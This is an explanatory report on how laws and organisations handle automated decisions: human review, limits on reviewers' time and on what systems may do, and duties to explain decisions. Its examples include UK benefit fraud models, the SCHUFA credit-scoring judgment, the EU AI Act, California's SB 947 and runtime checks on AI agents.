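# Human review, resource limits and explanation duties for automated AI decisions

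## Automated decisions, human review and the kinds of opacity

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an official, manager or clinician would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan, which applicants reach an interview, whose benefit stops, which scans need a second look and which accounts a platform closes. Some of this software follows rules written by people. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from records of past cases. The program's immediate output is an AI-driven conclusion, meaning a score, flag, classification or recommendation about a case. The conclusion becomes an automated decision if it takes effect on someone or something without a person substantively deciding.

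Lawmakers and organisations rely mainly on two safeguards for automated decisions, human review and explanation duties. An explanation duty is a rule requiring reasons for a decision or information about its logic. Both safeguards take staff time, and both are difficult because people often cannot find out, or cannot understand, how a system reached its conclusion.

### From a benefit claim to a decision

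Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimated that fraud and error in them amounted to between zero and £60 million. The DWP has used a machine learning model to look for fraudulent requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

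DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the process. When a request comes in, the benefit's computer system sends details of the claim to the model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. The model estimates the probability that the new request is fraudulent. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that if this score is above a threshold, the request goes to a member of staff, who reads the available information and approves or declines it. For referred requests that are approved, the median delay is one day. If DWP declines a request, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and the underlying Universal Credit claim continues separately.

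DWP says the model does no automated decision-making in this process, which is right for refusals. But DWP describes requests that none of its fraud controls picks out as "approved automatically", and the money usually goes out the same day. These approvals are automated decisions too, though welcome ones. Under this arrangement, staff handle the decisions where a mistake would do most harm, since a wrong refusal leaves a household without money for its bills. Other claimants avoid a check, whereas DWP used to require everyone to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. The direct savings are modest. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, DWP credited the model with about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected over three years, saving less than £5 million.

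In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, ministers said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model does refer requests to staff because of their fraud risk, so the answer is accurate only if a check before payment does not count as an investigation. A month later, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP was testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions.

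### Where a person can enter

People shape the outcome before any claim arrives, when they choose the training data, set the threshold and run a pilot. Once a system is live, there is commonly either a human in the loop, who must approve or change each conclusion before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can step in. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the law on such arrangements, uses the first term more broadly, counting anyone "involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision" as in the loop, whether or not that person's approval is necessary. In the stricter sense, DWP has a human in the loop only for the requests it flags and for a random sample of low-risk ones that it sends to staff as a comparison.

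The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers human review most valuable before a decision takes effect. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes this as the stage at which an operator can still prevent harm. An appeal comes afterwards, and only if the affected person knows there is something to challenge and has the energy to do it.

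Audits come later still, so an auditor who samples past decisions finds errors after they have caused harm, and people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their own cases. But some faults show up only when many decisions are compared. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, compared age groups and found that the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag requests from people aged 55 to 65 as requests from those aged 35 to 44. Staff then refused flagged requests from the older group only 0.58 times as often as those from the younger group. No caseworker could have noticed this by reading one file. DWP kept the model running and decided to retrain it. The assessment also has a weakness, because it counts a flag as correct whenever staff refused the payment, even if the model and staff were both wrong.

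Knowing that a person is involved at one of these points tells us little, because that person could have any of several roles. Crootof and her co-authors list correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking the blame and slowing things down, among others. They warn of a trap in which policymakers respond to every shortcoming of an algorithm by adding a human, with little thought about how the two will work together. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, though legal tests of it differ in their wording. According to the EDPS, Poland's job centres failed to meet that standard between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three groups, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or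 forbade overrides.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. When it occurs, a decision that a person formally makes is effectively automated.

DWP guards against it by not showing reviewers the score or telling them that a model sent the case. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts that the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model on applications for childcare benefit, and that a civil servant had to review by hand each person it flagged, with no information about why the score was high. The Dutch reviewer knew that the person was under suspicion but could not test that suspicion, whereas a DWP reviewer is supposed to judge the request afresh, as if there had been no suspicion at all. Withholding the score is a sensible safeguard when the reviewer judges the case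 afresh, but it would severely hamper a reviewer whose task is to check the model's reasoning.

### Scarce reviewers and capped systems

"Resource limits" can mean two things in this field. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. An automation cap limits the number, value or speed of a system's actions, or the computing power they use, before the system must stop or refer the matter to a person. An organisation chooses its automation caps, but it usually has to accept a shortage of reviewers.

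Both appear in a case that involved matching records, without a machine learning score. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which parents generally lose if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, it compared its list of claimants with airline data held by the Home Office. The data were imperfect because a booking does not prove that anyone flew. Experienced staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for signs that the parent still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

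The experienced staff were not available for the full rollout in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries in about three months, suspending payment at the start of each one and asking the family to prove that it lived in the UK. Many eligible families went without payments in the meantime. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border appeared in the data never to have returned. The auditors estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated proved ineligible, against 54% in the pilot, but they caution that changes in the process make the two figures hard to compare. HMRC attributes the fall to a decision to let claimants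 confirm their eligibility by telephone.

After that, people intervened at nearly every point of entry. HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants by February 2026. Managers stopped new enquiries at the end of October, and internal and external auditors reviewed what had happened. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC (2026) accepted that it had made errors in its first use of the data. When it restarted enquiries in March 2026, it gave families a month to reply before any suspension, restored the payroll check at the start of the process, and capped new cases at 50 a week, later 100, compared with an average of well over a thousand a week in the first rollout.

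The cap let staff keep up and limited how many families a new mistake could affect, but it could not improve the grounds for any single enquiry. The payroll check and the month's notice did improve those grounds, and HMRC could have used both without a cap.

### Sources of opacity and audiences for explanation

An opaque decision is one whose grounds the affected person, the reviewer or an auditor cannot find out or understand. Secrecy is the simplest cause. DWP withholds the architecture, training data and scale of use from its record of the advances model, under the law-enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. One reason for doing so is that a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could change them. Campaigners object that DWP withholds too much. Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP went to court to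 try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Private suppliers add trade secrets, and Smith (2025) notes in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that when several organisations build and run a system together, it becomes hard to find anyone who is accountable for the whole system.

Opacity can also come from a lack of expertise, when people have the information but can't understand it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country had the output of a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence between partners, but the EDPS reports that many lacked the training to interpret it. A specialist might have no trouble with the same output.

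The most complex models are opaque even to specialists. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that engineers can inspect every operation a deep neural network performs on its input, but there are too many to survey, and no single operation corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Engineers know in general terms what the network does, but not why it gave one output rather than another. Its mistakes are therefore hard to foresee. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and engineers tend to discover errors of this sort only when they occur.

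The popular term "black box" covers all of these causes. The glossary in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) applies it to any system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal workings are unknown, for whatever reason. The remedy depends on the cause. Disclosure ends secrecy and training supplies expertise, but neither makes a very complex model easier to follow. To address complexity, an organisation can choose an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to trace how it gets from inputs to output, or add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model has run. Secrecy may also hide whether a model is complex. DWP withholds the architecture of its advances model, so the model could be a short list of weighted factors or something that nobody could follow.

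The right explanation depends on who needs it. A claimant refused by DWP wants to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct or dispute them. A reviewer needs help spotting the cases the system gets wrong. Auditors need far more material. To examine a risk score that Rotterdam had used on welfare recipients, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, the source code and the training data. This took months of negotiation, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it approached that provided all three.

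An explanation that satisfies one of these people can fail another. In Smith's example, a claimant who is refused a benefit may get a good explanation of her own refusal that reveals nothing about bias in the data. An auditor can learn something from DWP's age figures, but a claimant of 60 cannot learn from them why the model picked out her request. The member of staff who handled it cannot tell her either, because they can explain the refusal but never knew that there had been a score.

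Buijsman would regard that last arrangement as at least partly sound. He argues that what needs explaining is the final decision, and that an opaque system may support a decision if a person can justify it without appeal to the system. The weakness in the DWP case is the referral. Being singled out for scrutiny may cause only a day's delay, but it is a heavy burden when, as with Child Benefit, payment stops until the family has proved its case.

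### The questions and the evidence

Three questions follow: which AI-driven conclusions need human review before they take effect, whether limits on reviewers' time or on what a system may do unasked keep opaque decisions in check, and whether explanation duties do. Philosophers disagree about the last question even in principle. Buijsman describes one camp as holding that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation, because doctors have long prescribed treatments without knowing why they work, and a less accurate but clearer tool would harm patients. He replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate final decisions, because the people using it may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. How often they do so is largely an empirical question.

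The evidence comes in several forms, and none can replace the others. Statutes, guidance and internal policies establish what organisations must do or have undertaken to do, but not what their staff do in practice. Formal models show which cases a team with limited capacity should review, or how a firm would respond to an explanation duty, but they rely on assumptions about errors and incentives that may not hold. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether review or explanation causes better decisions, because the researcher knows the right answer to each case and can change one thing at a time. However, the participants are often not professionals, and their choices have no serious consequences.

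Records from deployed systems cover decisions with real stakes, but they usually don't show which decisions were correct. They may not even be enough to calculate the override rate, which is the share of a system's conclusions that reviewers change. DWP, for example, has disclosed roughly 7,000 rejections, but its public record withholds how many requests the model handles. Case reports give more detail about how a failure happened, but the cases they cover are seldom typical. Compliance audits can show how many organisations publish a notice or answer a request for reasons, but a different kind of study is needed to find out whether people understood the answers they received or could act on them.

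## What laws say about which decisions need a person or an explanation

The best-known legal test for automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have serious effects on a person. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have since copied parts of the test and rejected others. They disagree mainly about how much a human reviewer must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated, and whether the people affected should get reasons even when a reviewer took part.

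### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained these three conditions in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency it concerned.

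The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court interpreted the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, which says a decision "may include a measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the end of a benefit. An effect can be similarly significant without changing legal rights. For example, nobody has a right to a bank loan, but a refusal may stop a family from buying a home. The wording does not require harm, so an automatic approval can qualify too.

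"Solely" is the most contested word in Article 22. Taken literally, it would exclude a decision from the article as soon as an employee clicked a button to confirm it. The regulation does not specify how much more a person has to do.

If all the conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the affected person has not objected. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the same rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic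 origin.

Article 22 therefore never requires a person to check a permitted automated decision before it takes effect. An organisation can involve a person beforehand, which takes the decision outside the article, or it can automate under an exception and offer review afterwards. Later review may be good enough for someone refused a phone contract, but it is a poor remedy for someone whose benefit has stopped, because they go without that money while they wait.

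### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

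The CJEU disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. The CJEU accepted this as fact and did not examine any lending records.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, the agency must explain the score and fit its scoring within one of the exceptions. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's credit scoring law provided a valid exception.

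The judgment does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it is drawing "strongly" on it. A lender that almost always follows the score meets the test. It is unclear whether a bank does if it refuses 70% of low scorers and accepts the rest after properly reviewing their finances. An applicant would struggle to find out whether her bank works this way or almost always follows the score.

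### What an explanation must contain

Article 15 of the GDPR also lets people subject to an automated decision under Article 22 demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on that phrase is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

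An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU recognised a right to an explanation but set different requirements. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An operator must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have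 changed the result. An agency might say that an applicant would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

This kind of explanation suits a person who wants to correct her data or dispute the outcome, but she might not know if it were false. CK had good reason to worry about this, because the score she received did not match the one that had lost her the contract. The court held that the agency must explain the difference.

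Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain a decision. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal them must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also lets the authority or court, rather than only the organisation, check the explanation against the real method, but only after a dispute has begun.

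### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Parliament later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

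British law defines "solely" automated decisions more clearly than European law does, but restricts them less. British organisations no longer need an exception for most significant automated decisions. They must have an ordinary legal basis for using the data, tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore automate refusals more freely than a German one, provided that a person reviews them on request.

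### Duties that remain when a person decides

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, covers even systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, managing workers, scoring credit and judging eligibility for public benefits. A system for one of these uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

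Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

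Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so a recruiter who took a system's advice would still have to explain the system's role.

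Articles 14 and 26 have little practical force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses described above, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

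Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendment did not postpone. Going by the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read strictly, these provisions mean that Article 86 is in force but applies to almost nothing. Existing systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a person refused a benefit with the help of one could have to wait until then for this right.

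The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 26's competence requirement for overseers remains, but it is among the requirements the EU has postponed.

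The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they used a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used. The notice must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, which is the argument SCHUFA made and lost in Europe. The American approach works because the lender has to find out the reasons for itself, even if another company produced the score.

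### Sole and primary reliance in California

California has gone further for workers with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

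Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as unproductive. Her employer could not legally dismiss her because of the flag alone. If the flag is the main reason, a manager must find support for it, perhaps in her personnel file, her work or interviews with witnesses. The employer must then give her a separate written notice saying that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the flag was only a minor reason, none of these extra duties applies.

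The act's drafting has two weaknesses. It does not define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. A manager could satisfy the statute's wording by checking a low productivity score against the faulty scanner records that caused it, without testing whether the score was accurate.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a gig worker from an app. They also gave workers a copy of twelve months of their data, while the version that passed gives them a description. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The bill now leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

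California's privacy regulations cover more of the economy, applying to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, healthcare and work, including work by independent contractors. Businesses must give notice before using it, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases let people opt out. They need not offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

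### The shared criteria

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding internal policy for federal departments, sets requirements by four impact levels instead of a single threshold. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that determines the system's level. Effects at level I are slight, brief and reversible, while those at level IV are very serious and permanent. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The duties to explain decisions also vary with the level.

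Canada's directive comes closest to using all five of the criteria that recur in these laws.

| Criterion | GDPR and UK GDPR | EU AI Act | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of effect | Legal or similarly significant | Listed high-risk uses; Article 86 also requires perceived harm | Discipline and dismissal (SB 947); listed areas of life (privacy rules) | Four impact levels |
| Degree of automation | Solely automated; in the UK, no meaningful human involvement | Includes systems that only advise | Sole or primary reliance (SB 947); replacing a human (privacy rules) | Includes systems that assist |
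| Reversibility | No separate test | Considered when adding uses to the high-risk list | No separate test | Helps set the impact level |
| Vulnerability of the person | Recital 71 advises against such decisions about children | Considered when adding uses to the high-risk list | No separate test | Part of the questionnaire |
| Discretion required | No separate test | Narrow procedural tasks may be exempt | No separate test | Part of the questionnaire |

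Whether the law requires human involvement or an explanation depends mainly on how severe a decision's effects are and how far the decision is automated. Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers whether harm can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are when it decides which uses belong on the high-risk list, but an organisation does not have to weigh these factors again for a particular applicant. The GDPR leaves them to whoever judges whether an effect is significant.

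Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Under this test, software may calculate a tax bill from agreed figures, but it may not decide whether a family's circumstances justify an exception. The test is easy to apply in advance because it depends on the wording of the rule the authority is carrying out, not on a prediction of how badly a mistake might hurt someone.

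### Three hard cases

If a bank almost always follows a credit score, the SCHUFA judgment makes the score a decision in its own right under EU law. Credit scoring is also on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention and an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. In Britain, the decision belongs to the bank's staff if they read the file and could realistically reach a different conclusion, even if they usually agree with the score. In the United States, the bank must give the applicant reasons however it made the decision. The American rule is the easiest for an applicant to use because she doesn't need to know the bank's procedures, but it gives her no right to have a person look at her case.

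The effect of a temporary account suspension depends on what the account is for. Losing access to a game for two days is an annoyance, but a taxi driver locked out of a work account for the same time loses two days' income. Even a temporary suspension can still cause harm, as families found when HMRC suspended their Child Benefit while it checked where they lived.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person must take any decision to suspend or terminate the account of a driver or other platform worker, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. For users of social media and other online platforms, the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons for a suspension, including any use of automation, and all but the smallest platforms must have qualified staff supervise the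 handling of complaints. Workers are therefore entitled to a human decision before they are suspended, while social media users are entitled to human involvement when they complain afterwards, which is sensible given what each group stands to lose. Coverage in California is less consistent. The state's privacy rules cover the suspension of contractors, but SB 947 no longer mentions deactivation except in a stray reference in its enforcement section.

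**Ranking software can leave most applications unread.** Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it interviewed, but nobody read the other 950 applications. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that a low rank is itself a decision, because it largely determined those applicants' rejection, and recital 71 specifically mentions online recruitment. The employer could reply that the software rejected nobody and the recruiter was free to read on, but that reply is weak if the recruiter never had time. Whether a decision is automated should depend on what happened to the individual applicant, not on how carefully the recruiter read other people's applications.

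The AI Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, even when a person makes the final choice. SB 947 does not cover hiring. California's privacy rules do, but an employer can refuse a request to opt out if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

### The token reviewer

Critics of Article 22 object that the word "solely" rewards organisations for adding token human approval. An organisation that openly automates its refusals has to find an exception, explain the logic and offer human review. If it pays someone to approve each refusal in a few seconds, it can claim to have none of these duties, even though the decision is just as automated in practice. The affected person then loses the right to an explanation and a proper review.

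Regulators and courts have said that token human involvement does not count. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, organisations cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, describing the human involvement as little more than symbolic. Britain has put the idea into its statute with the words "meaningful human involvement". Under California's more exact privacy regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

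Under SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, so a bank can't avoid the rules on such decisions by having an employee sign a form afterwards. This applies only where someone can prove that the score plays a determining role.

It is also hard to prove whether the other tests are met. A rejected applicant cannot see whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on her file or ten seconds. SB 947 handles this problem best. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. That would be difficult for an employer without records of its reviews. But the employer can still argue that the manager's own opinion was the main reason, so the parties would dispute whether it relied "primarily" on the system rather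 than whether it relied "solely" on it.

It is better to require explanations whether or not the decision was fully automated, as American credit law and Article 86 do. A person refused a loan needs the reasons just as much if an employee took part, and the lender can't avoid giving them by adding a token reviewer. The same approach does not work for human review, because a rule requiring a person in every case has to specify what that person must do, and an overloaded reviewer can formally comply with most such rules without properly reviewing the case.

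Legal texts cannot show how often that happens, or whether organisations obey the rules. CK's case is a reason not to assume that they do. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, and the decision became final. The company sent nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had already done enough. CK was still in court seeking an explanation for why she was refused a €10 phone contract when the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won.

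## How organisations check automations against law and their own policies

An organisation can't apply these laws until it knows which automated systems it runs and what each one decides. Regulators therefore recommend that organisations first list their systems, then check each one for as long as it is in use. These checks draw on data protection audits, bank supervision and, more recently, guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, using tools such as databases and payment services.

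A payments company might use a model to look for accounts that fraudsters control. Freezing these accounts prevents theft, but an honest customer whose account is frozen by mistake may be unable to pay her rent. The company must decide which freezes a person should check before they take effect, and must be able to show afterwards that the check happened.

### Inventories and rules

A company starts with an inventory of its automated systems, which records what each one is for, who is responsible for it, who supplied it and what happens as a result of its output. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators describe inventories as common practice. The guidance replaced guidance from 2011 in April 2026. It is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

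The definition of a model determines what goes on the list. The US definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. HMRC's comparison of benefit claims with airline records would probably not have counted as a model, although it led HMRC to suspend payments to families. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these technologies.

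Singapore's central bank took a broader approach, issuing guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, with requirements taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports that the proposed version called for an inventory of every use of AI in a firm. Such an inventory would still miss software that harms people without using AI, so an organisation that wants to find all its automated decisions should list systems by their effects on people.

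Next, the company records which laws and internal policies apply to each system, in terms specific enough to check. A promise to treat customers fairly is too vague, but the company can check a rule that a person must approve any freeze on an account that receives wages, because software can detect the wages and an auditor can look for the approval.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such records. It covers the task, the AI system, the people using it and the organisation around them, and then the same details about whoever oversees them. The template came out of a seminar of specialists in fields including law, psychology and computer science, who tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the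 work to the other. The exercise relied on expert judgement and did not test whether organisations that use the template make fewer mistakes.

### Tiers and triggers

A risk tier determines how much checking a system gets. Under the US guidance, a bank considers how much of its business depends on a model, what the model is for, and its complexity, assumptions and data. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. A model that wrongly froze 200 small accounts might rank low, because the bank would lose little money even if the customers suffered badly. A company that also wants to protect customers has to score the harm to them separately.

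The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of Dayos, an automation company that scored requests to its own IT helpdesk on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. For these, an agent acts once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

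The scoring is simple enough for other organisations to copy, but they need to answer the questions carefully. Dayos put requests for access in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access, but the employee may already have read a confidential file. The employee who wanted the access also confirms the agent's proposal, so her confirmation is a weak check on whether she should have it.

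A tier covers a whole system or type of request, while a trigger sends an individual case to a person. Some triggers depend on the action. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The payments company might therefore require approval for any freeze that would block wages, regardless of the model's confidence.

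Other triggers depend on the case. One is a score close to the threshold, which indicates uncertainty. Another is an unusual case. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median, and the EDPS describes a benefit claim in which official income records contradict the claimant's declaration. Policies can also conflict, as when the fraud team's rule requires an immediate freeze but the rule on vulnerable customers requires a telephone call first. Software can detect this conflict, but a person should resolve it unless managers have already decided which rule takes priority.

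Triggers based on uncertainty have a serious weakness, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to pass the case to a human. Triggers based on the action avoid both problems, but may send reviewers far more cases than they can handle.

### Checks before an action runs

Just before an agent acts, a runtime policy check compares the proposed action with the rules, then allows it, blocks it or pauses it for a person to review. The simplest approach is to write the rules into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not follow them. IMDA prefers limits built into the surrounding system, so that an agent has no access to a tool it must not use.

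Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses such limits for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and records anything outside it. These limits would stop a transfer of ten times the normal payroll. They might not stop an overpayment to one employee if the total stayed under the limit, because the hardware checks only whether an action is within the rules.

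Many rules can't be turned into automated checks. Software can test whether a transfer exceeds £10,000, but not whether a family's circumstances are exceptional. When a rule requires that kind of judgement, software can at most recognise that the rule may apply and pass the case to a person.

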